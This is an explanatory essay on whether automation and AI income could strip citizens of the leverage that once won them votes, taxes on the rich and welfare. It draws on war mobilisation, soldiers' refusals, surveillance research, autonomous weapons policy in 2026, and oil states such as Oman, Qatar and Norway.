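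Moral and religious movements sometimes persuaded people to act against their economic interests. British campaigners, many of them Quakers and evangelical Christians, spent decades demanding the abolition of slavery, and Parliament abolished it in most of the empire in 1833. A large revolt that began in Jamaica in 1831 also added to the pressure for abolition. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, and paid the enslaved people nothing. Later, Catholic social teaching shaped the Christian Democratic parties that helped to build large welfare states in Germany, the Netherlands and elsewhere.

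Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that new moral ideas explain why poor men got the vote. The writings of Rousseau and Thomas Paine were known across Europe by the early nineteenth century, but Germany and Sweden became democracies much later than France and Britain. Acemoglu and Robinson make an exception for women's suffrage, which British campaigners won in 1918 and 1928 without seriously threatening revolution. They reason that changed values were enough in this case because giving women the vote did not greatly increase redistribution from rich to poor.

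This exception matters for a world without wages because compassion for the poor does not depend on the value of their labour. It is most likely to succeed when helping them is cheap. In the example of ten years of 20% growth, meeting everyone's basic needs cost 3.3% of national income, and many owners might accept that on moral grounds alone. If scarce land and energy raised the cost to 30%, far fewer probably would.

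### The worry that democracy needs industry

In 2021 the researcher Ben Garfinkel drew on Acemoglu and Robinson's work in *Is Democracy a Fad?*, an early essay on how automation could remove the conditions for democracy. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Some ancient Greek states were fairly democratic, but they lasted only a few hundred years.

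Garfinkel thinks industry made democracy less frightening to elites, partly because factories are harder to redistribute than land. A large estate can be split into small farms that still grow food, but a car factory can't be usefully split, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrialists also gained from some public spending, because it educated the workers they needed. Meanwhile, refusing democracy became more dangerous, because workers living close together in cities could organise, a strike in one industry could stop many others, and governments came to rely on mass armies.

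Full automation would reverse much of this. Strikes would stop working, and machines might suppress protests more effectively than people can. Elites would also have more to fear from elections. If most voters lived on state payments and a small group lived on investments, voters might demand very large transfers, especially since nobody could claim to have earned a fortune by working harder. Garfinkel compares the industrial age to a valley between farming and automation, where democracy can grow for a while.

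Garfinkel put the chance at about 4 in 5 that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies in a thousand years, if people and states still exist then. One reader objected that some trends last much longer than two centuries and that nobody had counted how many, so the reader would have stayed closer to 50% until someone did. That seems a fair criticism of the number, but it doesn't affect the argument about automation.

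Garfinkel accepts that this story ignores culture and fails to explain many cases. India, for example, adopted universal suffrage in its 1950 constitution, when about seven in ten of its workers were in farming and most adults could not read. It has elected its governments ever since, except during an emergency in the 1970s, when the government jailed opponents and postponed elections. India's leaders had promised universal suffrage during the independence struggle, long before the country had the industrial economy that Garfinkel describes. But they had also needed millions of ordinary people to join boycotts and strikes against British rule.

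## Soldiers, police and the state's need for willing people

A government that wants to break a strike needs soldiers or police who will do it, and many of them have relatives among the strikers. Rulers have also needed people to fight their wars and to pay taxes without an official standing over each of them. People can refuse to do any of these things, which gives them leverage over the state even if no employer needs their work.

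### Bargaining over war

The sociologist Charles Tilly, in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, explains how war gave European subjects bargaining power. To defeat their rivals, rulers had to get men, food, weapons and money from the people they ruled. Collecting these took tax offices, courts and police, so preparing for war built up the state. Where ordinary people resisted strongly, rulers made concessions that limited what they could do later, such as guarantees of rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal. Resistance achieved more when part of the ruling class joined in. The gentry's opposition to Charles I in the 1640s changed English institutions far more than the rebellions of the previous century had.

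War also raised taxes, which seldom fell back to their old level. During the Napoleonic Wars, British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income. But war did not always bring rights. Prussia recruited a large army from a small population and ended up with an enormous bureaucracy. Its kings ruled without a national parliament until the 1840s.

Tilly's remarks on newer states are the most relevant to automated armies. Many former colonies got their weapons and training from a foreign power, in return for commodities or an alliance, so their rulers never had to bargain with their own people for an army. The armed forces then overshadowed every other organisation in the country, and officers had a strong incentive to seize power. A ruler who buys an army of robots would be in a similar position. The ruler would still need money for the robots, but if it came from a few AI companies, the ruler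 would bargain with their owners instead of the public.

The political scientist Margaret Levi (2009), in *The Democratization of Compliance*, argues that governing by consent costs less and is less dangerous than governing by force. She calls most tax payment quasi-voluntary, because people choose to pay but know they could be penalised if they don't. Their consent depends on whether they think the government is fair and expect other citizens to do their part. The Skytte Prize committee, which honoured Levi's work, says rulers can manage without consent, but they have to watch people, bribe them or wall them in, and are never really secure.

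Suppose a country has 10 million taxpayers and one inspector can pursue 100 of them a year. If 95% pay willingly, the state needs 5,000 inspectors for the rest. If people decide the system is unfair and only half pay willingly, it needs 50,000. This gives the government a good reason to seem fair. If software could check every bank account and collect what people owe, a few hundred inspectors might be enough in either case, and the government would have much less reason to seem fair.

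### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

The best evidence that people gained financially from military service comes from taxes. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2015) compares the top rate of income tax, which applies to the last dollar of the highest incomes, in 20 countries from 1800 to 2013. The First World War pushed this rate up sharply. Michigan Radio quotes the book's figures for three countries that raised mass armies. The top rate rose from 7% to 77% in the United States and from 2% to 50% in France, while Canada, which had no federal income tax before 1917, charged 72.5% by 1920.

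According to *Taxation as Compensation*, Hemel's review of Scheve and Stasavage's book, the average top tax rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920 in countries that mobilised for the First World War, and from 10% to 17% in countries that did not. The 63% may be too high, since a chart in Scheve and Stasavage's slides only goes up to 50%, but the gap between the two groups is very large either way.

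Over the whole period, mobilising for a mass war went with a rise of 15 to 17 percentage points in the top tax rate, while giving all men the vote did not raise it. This counts against Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which the poor use their votes to tax the rich. It does not refute the model, because the tax there takes the same percentage from everyone and redistributes through the payments it funds. Hemel also points out that Scheve and Stasavage leave out women's suffrage, which other researchers have linked to more redistribution.

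Wartime governments did raise other taxes, but by much less for people on low incomes. Scheve and Stasavage reproduce estimates of the share of income that people in Britain paid in all taxes together:

| Yearly income | 1913 | 1918 | 1937 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5.4% | 9.9% | 10.4% | 19.1% |
| £1,000 | 5.2% | 16.9% | 11.8% | 32.2% |
| £10,000 | 8.0% | 42.5% | 39.1% | 68.3% |
| £50,000 | 8.4% | 50.6% | 56.7% | 90.7% |

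Scheve and Stasavage think the wars changed what people considered fair. The state forced young men to risk their lives while factory owners stayed home and made more money from war orders. Heavy taxes on the rich would make up for some of this, and campaigners called them the "conscription of wealth". In April 1917 Canada's finance minister was still rejecting an income tax. The government announced conscription in May and introduced an income tax bill in July. In the British Parliament, the share of arguments about fair taxation that appealed to such compensation rose from less than 6% before the war to 62% during it, according to Hemel.

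Hemel suspects that bargaining power mattered more than good arguments. Railways could carry millions of men to the front, and weapons were not yet accurate enough at long range to replace them. Infantry was therefore scarce and valuable, and the poor and the middle class, who supplied most of it, could demand a lot in return.

Neither explanation accounts for how long the high rates lasted. Britain's top rate peaked at 60% in 1920 and 1921, after the fighting had ended. The American rate stayed above 90% for more than a decade after the Korean War, then fell to 70% as the government was sending more troops to Vietnam. Perhaps taxes are hard to cut once a state depends on the revenue, which would strengthen the case for setting up payments before wages fall.

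Researchers also disagree about how wartime destruction affected taxes on the rich. Scheve and Stasavage report that Britain and the United States, which lost little capital, raised these taxes as much as France, which lost a lot. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* finds much smaller increases in countries with severe damage, where politicians worried that high taxes would slow rebuilding. If that is right, the fear of discouraging investment can outweigh even a strong moral claim.

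The two explanations lead to different expectations about AI. If people won higher taxes on the rich through bargaining power, they lose that power when armies no longer need many of them. If the taxes came from concerns about fairness, another unequal policy could take the place of conscription. A government that gave AI companies cheap public land, or let them use people's work without payment, would give voters a similar argument for taxing the rich. In the Freeman Spogli Institute interview *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, Scheve expects drones and professional soldiers to fight future wars and sees no return to the top tax rates of the post-war years.

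### Veterans, pensions and the cases that do not fit

Governments also rewarded soldiers directly. By the early 1890s, pensions for Union veterans of the Civil War and their families took about 40% of the US federal budget. The GI Bill of 1944 offered Second World War veterans tuition, unemployment pay and cheap loans, and nearly eight million of them used it for education or training. The bill did less for Black veterans, because local officials and banks in the South often turned them away.

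In Britain the rewards went to nearly everyone, perhaps because wartime bombing and rationing had affected nearly everyone. William Beveridge published his plan for social insurance in December 1942. The Labour government elected in 1945 carried out much of it, and the National Health Service opened in 1948.

Sweden, however, fought in neither world war and built one of the world's most generous welfare states. It introduced a pension for almost the whole population in 1913. Switzerland also stayed out of both wars and started its national old-age insurance in 1948. Military service may still have contributed to these programs, because both countries kept conscript armies. Switzerland called up more than 400,000 men in 1939, out of a population of about four million, and Swedish campaigners for the vote used the slogan "one man, one gun, one vote". But the size of the Swedish welfare state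 owes more to unions and elections than to any war.

Dictatorships raised some of the largest armies in history without giving their people more political power. About 34 million people served in the Soviet forces during the Second World War. In 1948, when it no longer needed them to fight, Stalin's government stopped the cash payments that came with their medals. Nazi Germany treated its soldiers' families better. The historian Götz Aly argues that it bought their loyalty with generous allowances, which it funded partly by plundering Jews and occupied countries.

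Scheve and Stasavage's results also suggest that people are better rewarded for war service where they can vote. By one of their two methods, a mass war raised the top tax rate by about 24 points in countries with competitive elections and by only 1 point elsewhere. By the other, it rose by 16 points with competitive elections and 11 without, a difference that could be due to chance. People who fight for a state can demand a reward, but they may find it hard to keep after the war if they can't vote.

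### When soldiers refuse to fire

Soldiers and police matter even in peacetime, because a ruler who wants to crush a protest has to get them to do it. Kulveit and colleagues see two resulting limits on governments. If a government does too much harm to the part of the population it recruits its forces from, those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Units and individuals can also refuse particular orders.

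In February 1917, by the calendar Russia then used, strikers and people protesting bread shortages filled the centre of Petrograd, the capital. On the 26th soldiers obeyed orders to fire and killed dozens of protesters. Overnight, men of the Volynsky regiment who had taken part in the shooting decided not to fire on the crowds again. In the morning they killed an officer and went to persuade other regiments to join them. By evening tens of thousands of soldiers had changed sides, and three days later the tsar abdicated.

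In Beijing in 1989, refusal to act against protesters did not spread through the army. When the government declared martial law on 20 May, crowds surrounded the army's lorries and the troops withdrew. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead it against the protesters, and a court martial later sentenced him to five years in prison. The leadership replaced him and then brought in troops from several parts of the country. On the night of 3 June, these troops shot their way to Tiananmen Square and killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

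Soldiers' refusal to obey protects people only if it spreads faster than a ruler can replace those who refuse. In Petrograd in 1917, many of the soldiers were recent conscripts who lived in the city and dreaded being sent to the front, and they could walk to the next barracks to urge others to join them. In Beijing in 1989, the government had two weeks to find units that would obey.

The number of people involved also matters. Suppose a crackdown needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them obey is

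0.95^20 = 36%.

If machines reduce the number of commanders to three, the chance that all of them obey rises to 86%. Real commanders watch one another, so one refusal makes others more likely, and a ruler can succeed despite a few refusals. Both effects change the odds, but a ruler who needs fewer people would still usually be safer.

A small force is also easier to buy. With $10 billion a year, a ruler can pay 500,000 soldiers $20,000 each or 5,000 technicians $2 million each. The soldiers have parents who need pensions and children who need schools, so a ruler who wants to keep them loyal has some reason to look after the public, whereas the technicians can pay for these things themselves.

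### Watching and administering with fewer people

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and at least 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million, or roughly one person in 60. It needed people both to inform and to read the reports. Cameras and software can do much of this work without people agreeing to inform on their neighbours.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested whether facial recognition helps suppress protest in China. They combined government purchasing records with news reports of unrest and found that local governments bought more facial recognition after protests in their area. To test whether the technology reduced later protests, they used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that normally encouraged protest had less effect in places that had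 bought more of the technology. Government contracts also led the companies that won them to develop more software, including products for private customers.

The study cannot show what people thought, and Chinese media may not report some protests. Surveillance also has limits. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns despite some of the densest camera networks in the world. The police used phone data to track down participants, but within weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions, which had also become very expensive and no longer contained the virus.

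Later work by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), finds that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import facial recognition from China, especially in years when they face unrest. Buyers in those countries do not need their own AI industry.

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu argues that a ruler who does not know which citizens are dangerous has to keep everyone fairly content, for example with better public services. If surveillance can identify the few who would lead a revolt, arresting them costs less. Xu compares Chinese counties before and after they got digital surveillance systems, and finds that arrests of activists and spending on public security rose while the provision of public goods fell. The evidence covers one country and an older technology, but the pattern is worrying because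 people lost services even though no one had automated their jobs.

Automated administration removes another group of people who could object. From 2015 the Australian government used a computer system, known as Robodebt, to compare welfare recipients' payments with their average yearly income and send demands for repayment. Officials had previously checked such cases by hand, but those who might have noticed errors no longer looked at each one. The method was unlawful, and the government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people before it abandoned the scheme in 2019 and 2020. Legal challenges, journalists and a public inquiry eventually held it to account, but a country without independent courts would have had no such remedy.

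AI systems could also refuse orders. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in 2026, Anthropic points out that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed many people's help, and asks Claude not to help with them. Such refusals could be a valuable protection if AI systems take over the work of officials and soldiers, but they depend on whoever trains the system. A government that wants an obedient model can train one or order one from a less scrupulous company. All copies of that model will probably obey, whereas soldiers in the same regiment may judge an order differently.

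### Autonomous weapons in late 2026

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets based on sensor data instead of human input. Drones already do much of the killing in wars, but people still control most of them. KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) cites a UN figure that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, and says humans remain in control, though from very far away. Activists say drones that can strike on their own have already appeared in some conflicts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

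On 21 November governments meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing international rules for autonomous weapons, but left open whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines, and Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had called for negotiations, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so that majority could not force negotiations there.

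Even a binding agreement might do little for protesters. The convention under which the talks take place covers wars, including civil wars, but excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A government could sign a new protocol to it and still use autonomous weapons against a demonstration without violating the treaty. Human rights law would apply, but it has not stopped governments from shooting demonstrators with ordinary guns.

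The US military is reorganising around drones and robots. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Vincent (2026) reports that further guidance followed on 30 November, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon wants to establish the command by October 2027 and plans to propose a leader by early January, but support in Congress looks weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

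For now the command is only a concept. The president can create it without a new law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation, as National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains. The US Army has more concrete plans to speed up the introduction of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles, supply boats and obstacle-clearing machines by the 2028 financial year.

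Armies still need people to hold ground, repair machines and bring up supplies. According to *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (Ryan, 2026), the new command is supposed to offer careers to both officers and enlisted soldiers. Ukraine and Russia already have separate drone forces, but they also keep hundreds of thousands of soldiers in the field. Ukraine lowered its conscription age from 27 to 25 in 2024, during the most intensive drone war up to that time.

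Putting down a protest may take fewer people than winning such a war, because the crowd has no artillery or jamming equipment. But a ruler would need machines that can tell a protester from a passer-by, or would have to accept killing both. Police also do a lot of work that drones cannot, such as searching a flat or questioning a witness. Until robots can do this work, a ruler who automates the army will still depend on the police.

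### Cheap drones for the other side

Drones and AI may also help people who resist a government. Ukraine turned to cheap drones because Russia had far more tanks and aircraft, and by one estimate drones now cause about 70% of Russian casualties. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI weapons, told KPBS that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build, including for individuals and criminal groups. Governments would find drones harder to control than nuclear weapons, which are few in number, because drones can be built from widely available parts such as small motors and cameras.

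Rebels have already used drones to fight governments. In Myanmar, groups fighting the military government overran many army bases in late 2023 with the help of modified commercial drones. The army then got more drones and jammers of its own, and the rebels lost much of their advantage. In Syria, rebels with home-made attack drones overthrew Bashar al-Assad in less than two weeks in late 2024. They advanced so quickly largely because badly paid government soldiers abandoned their posts, which an army of machines would not have done.

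Ukraine's forces also have a state behind them, with factories, taxes and foreign allies, so they are a poor guide to what unemployed citizens could do. If both sides can use the same technology, the side with more factories and computing power will usually have more of it. The resisters' best hope may be that data centres and power lines are cheaper to destroy than to defend. They are expensive, fixed and hard to protect everywhere, so their owners might prefer to pay for social peace. That would give citizens back some of the leverage of a strike, but through much more violent means, and it would reward people who can organise an attack more than those who most need help.

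Weakening the state could also leave it unable to support people. *Will AGI destabilize liberal institutions?*, a newsletter article about a paper on AI and free societies, warns that AI could make a state so strong that nobody can resist it, or arm private groups until the state cannot keep order. In the second case, people might be free of a tyrant but would have no tax office to collect the money for a basic income.

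Jedlička (2026) is more hopeful. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he says he thinks gloomy forecasts, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, leave out conflict and assume that society will drift towards disaster without serious opposition. People react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, so they may organise against AI long before it can replace them. Soldiers, police and officials would be especially well placed to do so, because governments need their help to test and introduce the machines. But they may not see the threat in time, because an army that recruits a little less each year and lets its soldiers retire can become much smaller over 20 years without dismissing anyone.

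## What oil states show about governments that do not need taxpayers

No government has yet run an economy without workers, but some have relied for decades on income that very few workers produce. Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, employs about 75,000 people in a country of more than 35 million, and oil supplies most of the government's revenue. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state because it lives mainly on income from a resource rather than taxes on its people. The government receives this money whether or not the public is educated, healthy or even employed, and the ruler decides how much of it to share.

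Oil states are the closest existing test of what governments might do with income from AI. The comparison is central to *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to lose their reason to invest in people.

### Two opposite predictions

A ruler who has oil income and only wants money seems to have little reason to invest in the population. Suppose teaching a child to read and count costs $1,000 and raises her adult income by $300 a year. A government that taxes income at 30% eventually gets back $90 a year. One that lives on oil and taxes income at only 3% gets $9 a year, less than the $1,000 would earn in a bank. Educated people may also be better at organising against the ruler. On this view, a small elite keeps the oil money and does little for everyone else.

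Rentier state theory, which scholars developed largely from Middle Eastern cases, predicts that rulers with plenty of oil money will be generous. They can give people free health care, cheap fuel and government jobs, and people who live well without paying taxes have less reason to demand a say in government.

Both have happened. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares two countries that were very poor in the 1970s and later had about the same income per person from natural resources.

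| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly resource income per person, 1995–2014 | Just over $8,000 | Just over $8,000 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average, 2010 | 32 | 89 |

Child mortality fell by about 7% a year in Oman and 2% a year in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle controls the oil money and most people remain very poor. The comparison slightly favors Oman, which has exported oil since 1967, while Equatorial Guinea has produced large amounts only since the mid-1990s. But after 15 years of oil wealth, Equatorial Guinea was still doing worse than the sub-Saharan African average.

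### Why Oman's rulers began to share

At first, Oman also looked like a case of neglect. Sultan Said bin Taimur kept the new oil money from his people, and his 1968 budget gave 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He thought schools would encourage rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

A revolt began in Oman's southern region of Dhofar in 1965. In 1968 its leaders became openly Marxist and set out to take over the whole country, and in 1969 another group began organising in the north. When the northern group attacked the army in 1970, Sultan Said's son Qaboos overthrew him with British support. Government spending had more than doubled by the following year. The number of pupils rose from 750 to 10,000 within about six months, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Qaboos also spent heavily on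 the army, which had defeated the rebels by 1976.

Eibl and Hertog conclude that oil-rich rulers share their wealth when they fear that a mass movement could overthrow them. A hypothetical example shows why fear could matter. A ruler earns $10 billion a year from oil and has a 4% chance each year of dying or retiring. If the ruler also has a 10% chance each year of being overthrown, they can expect about seven more years in power, worth $71 billion. Spending $2 billion a year on welfare that cuts the risk of overthrow to 2% would extend this to nearly 17 years and leave the ruler with $133 billion. But if the risk was only 1% and welfare cut it to 0.2%, the same spending would reduce the ruler's total from $200 billion to $190 billion.

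To test whether Oman was typical, Eibl and Hertog looked at countries where a movement seriously threatened to take over the central government. They compared each with a weighted mix of countries that faced no such threat but had developed similarly until then. In nine threatened countries that were rich in oil, secondary school enrolment over the next 15 years was about 15 percentage points higher than in the comparison group. In 13 with little or no oil, the difference was close to zero, probably because those governments could not afford both soldiers and schools. Separatist revolts made little difference to secondary enrolment in oil states, perhaps because better schools rarely satisfy people who want their own country.

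Nine countries is a small sample, and neglect may cause revolts. The effect appeared only with left-wing movements, which usually demand redistribution. Governments also became more repressive as well as more generous. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Bahrain's king gave every family 1,000 dinars, about $2,650, and within weeks crushed the protests with the help of Saudi troops.

*Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but handing over a small share can trigger it. It also finds that paying people directly prevents conflict better than giving the money to local governments.

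The left-wing movements that threatened Oman's rulers had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but the government has provided generous public services ever since. This is hard to reconcile with Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which an unelected elite stops paying once a revolt becomes unlikely. Eibl and Hertog suggest that welfare is hard to take away because cuts help opponents mobilize support. After the oil price fell, Saudi Arabia cut allowances for public employees in September 2016, then restored them seven months later amid online calls for protests.

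That is encouraging, but it depends on rulers who worry about protests. Drago and Laine object that such rulers could return to repression at any time, and that AI surveillance and drones would make repression safer for them.

### Workers without protection

Migrant workers in the Gulf show that producing things is not enough to earn people protection. In Qatar, foreigners make up almost nine in ten residents and about 95% of the workforce. They build the roads, clean the hospitals and keep the gas plants running. The minimum wage is 1,000 riyals a month, about $275, plus food and housing. Qatari citizens get free schooling and health care, and most of those who work have well-paid jobs with the state.

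Migrants can't vote or form unions, and the government can deport those who protest. In August 2022 at least 60 workers demonstrated in Doha because their employer had not paid them for months. The authorities detained some of them and deported several, but also promised to pay the missing wages.

These migrant workers produce a great deal, but each is easy to replace. If an employer can recruit a replacement on a two-year contract for $1,000, it gains nothing by paying the current worker more than about $42 a month extra to stay. This is true whether the worker brings in $1,000 a month or $10,000, as long as someone else would do the same job for the same pay. Most migrants still earn more than they could at home, which is why they come, but they have little power to demand a share of the oil money.

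The Gulf therefore contradicts the simple idea that governments look after whoever does the work. It fits better with the idea that people need leverage, which migrants there lack because employers can fly in replacements if they strike. Pessimists could add that AI would put everyone in the migrants' position, since a machine could always replace them.

Optimists can point to Qatar's citizens, who live well even though foreigners do most of the work. Citizenship, family ties to people in government and the rulers' fear of unrest all protect them. In a good future, all of humanity might live like them, with machines in place of the foreign workers.

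However, Qatar has fewer than half a million citizens, so it can afford to treat them generously. If it divided the same money among all its roughly three million residents, each citizen would get less than a sixth as much. This gives a government a reason to keep the number of citizens small, and it may be able to reduce that number. Between August 2024 and May 2025, Kuwait took citizenship away from more than 37,000 people, most of them women who had become Kuwaiti through marriage. Someone whose income depends on being a citizen needs a court that can stop the government from revoking their citizenship.

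### Norway had its institutions first

Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969, but its government neither neglected its citizens nor became a dictatorship. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and already had an efficient bureaucracy with little corruption, a working legal system and a critical press.

Norway's government says it puts all its net income from petroleum into a public wealth fund and each year withdraws enough to cover the gap between its spending and its other revenue. To make the money last for future generations, it aims to spend only the fund's expected return after inflation. It put that return at 4% a year in 2001 and has used 3% since the 2018 budget, according to the government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. The actual return from 1998 to 2025 was 4.3% a year after inflation and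 costs, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*.

At the end of September 2026, Norway's sovereign wealth fund held about $2.35 trillion, according to Habertürk's *Norveç Varlık Fonu 30 milyar dolar kaybetti* (2026). This is roughly $420,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people. The fund has shares in about 7,100 companies and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares (Hindustan Times' *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund loses $30 billion in Q3*, 2026).

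Norway's government expects to spend 2.7% of the fund this year, according to *The Revised National Budget* (2026), or about $11,000 per person. The money goes into the budget that pays for hospitals and pensions, and none is sent to citizens as a cheque. Even the largest fund of its kind therefore provides only a little over half of the $20,000 used earlier to illustrate the cost of basic needs. Blöchliger, writing for the OECD, describes a debate in Norway about stricter budget rules, because withdrawals pay for a growing share of public spending and the fund's value could suddenly drop.

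Norway is a limited test of how governments behave when they do not need taxpayers, because its government still needs them. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway, against 75% in Saudi Arabia, according to *The Intelligence Curse*. Most Norwegian adults have jobs and pay income tax. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can manage a large extra income well, but it has never had to do without its people's work.

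### The dispute over oil and democracy

People can be well fed under a dictator, but a say in government gives them some way to defend what they receive. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of the research, finds robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive and increases some types of corruption. Oil can also contribute to violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries.

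Haber and Menaldo challenged this view in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Many oil states are in the Middle East and might have been dictatorships without oil, so comparing them with other countries can mislead. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over long periods, with some data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for them to become less democratic as their resource income grew. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, only eight showed the pattern that a resource curse would produce, while 19 showed the opposite.

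Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and agreed that there was no strong evidence of a curse before the 1970s. But until 1918 no country produced $100 worth of oil per person a year in today's terms, and in 1949 only four did. For most of the next two decades, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from developing countries' oil. Then governments took over the oil fields or forced better contracts on the companies. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

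From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, those without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers, the rate for the others was five times as high.

They also found that following only the countries that had resources can hide the harm resources do. Suppose oil states' average democracy score rises from 20 to 30 while other countries' average rises from 20 to 60. Anyone who looked only at the oil states would conclude that oil had done no harm. Similarly, after the 1970s, oil states became somewhat more democratic but fell further behind the rest of the world.

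Andersen and Ross make the stronger case for recent decades, although they admit they cannot prove that government control of oil profits caused the change. The size of the effect is also uncertain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if they date the change to 1980, but by 4.7 points if they date it to 1984.

Their explanation implies that transferring income from AI to the state, for example through a public wealth fund, might help an authoritarian government stay in power, though it could also pay for everyone's needs. Private companies now receive most of that income, much as oil companies received most of the income from oil before the 1970s. The danger of transferring it would depend on whether parliament and the courts could control how officials spent the money.

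Oil may do less harm to democracy in countries that are already democratic. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, studied 12 developing countries after their oil discoveries had peaked. They compared each with a weighted mix of similar countries that had not reached such a peak. On average, the 12 countries' democracy scores were 8% lower than those of the comparison group. India and Colombia, the only two with high scores beforehand, showed no clear effect.

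Masi and Ricciuti measured what happened after new oil finds began to decline, when a ruler might want to keep others away from what was left. *The Intelligence Curse* treats their finding as evidence about what happens when a country discovers oil. Their sample does not include Norway. Two countries are also very few, and oil has never been more than a small part of India's economy.

Kuwait comes closer to a democracy that does not need taxpayers. It has no personal income tax, oil supplies around 90% of government revenue, and the state employs most working citizens. It also had the most powerful elected parliament in the Gulf, which could question ministers and force them out. Emirs suspended parliament in 1976 and 1986, each time for about five years or more, and again in May 2024 for up to four years. During each suspension, Kuwaitis went without an elected parliament but kept their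 free health care and state salaries.

### What happens when a state starts to tax

In the bargaining over taxes that Tilly describes, people first start to make demands of a state that wants their money. An experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo tested this step. In 2016 the provincial government in the city of Kananga began to collect property tax from ordinary residents, almost none of whom had paid it before. It randomly chose which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods the collectors would visit first. The collectors went door to door, registered each owner, wrote a tax number on the wall and asked for the money.

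Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), found that 11.6% of owners paid in neighbourhoods that tax collectors visited, compared with 0.1% elsewhere. Residents of the visited neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31%. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and lost time, so people were acting out of more than idle curiosity. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the collectors' visits and found no sign that the effect was fading.

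People who had paid the tax took part no more than those who had not, but people the collectors had registered took part more. Bargaining seems to be the best explanation. One resident complained that erosion was threatening the neighbourhood while the government did nothing, and asked, "so why should we pay?" Residents of taxed neighbourhoods also came to believe that the provincial government had more money and more responsibility for public services. This may have added to the effect, because people have more reason to make demands of a government they think can meet them.

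The experiment shows that people ask for more when a state tries to tax them. It does not show that they get it, or that people used to making demands would stop if their taxes disappeared. Taxation need not lead to representation. Saudi Arabia introduced a 5% value-added tax in 2018 and tripled the rate in 2020, and it still has no elected parliament. A tax included in shop prices may also provoke fewer demands than one collected at the door.

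The consumption taxes that Korinek and Lockwood recommend would not give bargaining power to people whose income comes from the government. If a government pays someone $20,000 a year from AI profits and takes back $4,000 when they shop, they cannot threaten to withhold the $4,000, because the government could have kept it in the first place. Weigel's residents could bargain because the province wanted income that they had earned themselves.

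### Where AI differs from oil

Oil runs out, and sensible rulers prepare for this. Saudi Arabia has encouraged private business and brought many more women into paid work, partly because it expects to need other income one day. In 36 countries whose oil production peaked, democracy scores were about nine percentage points above trend 15 years after the peak. AI companies have to keep replacing their chips, but they don't depend on a deposit that will run out, so a government might never need to depend on its taxpayers again.

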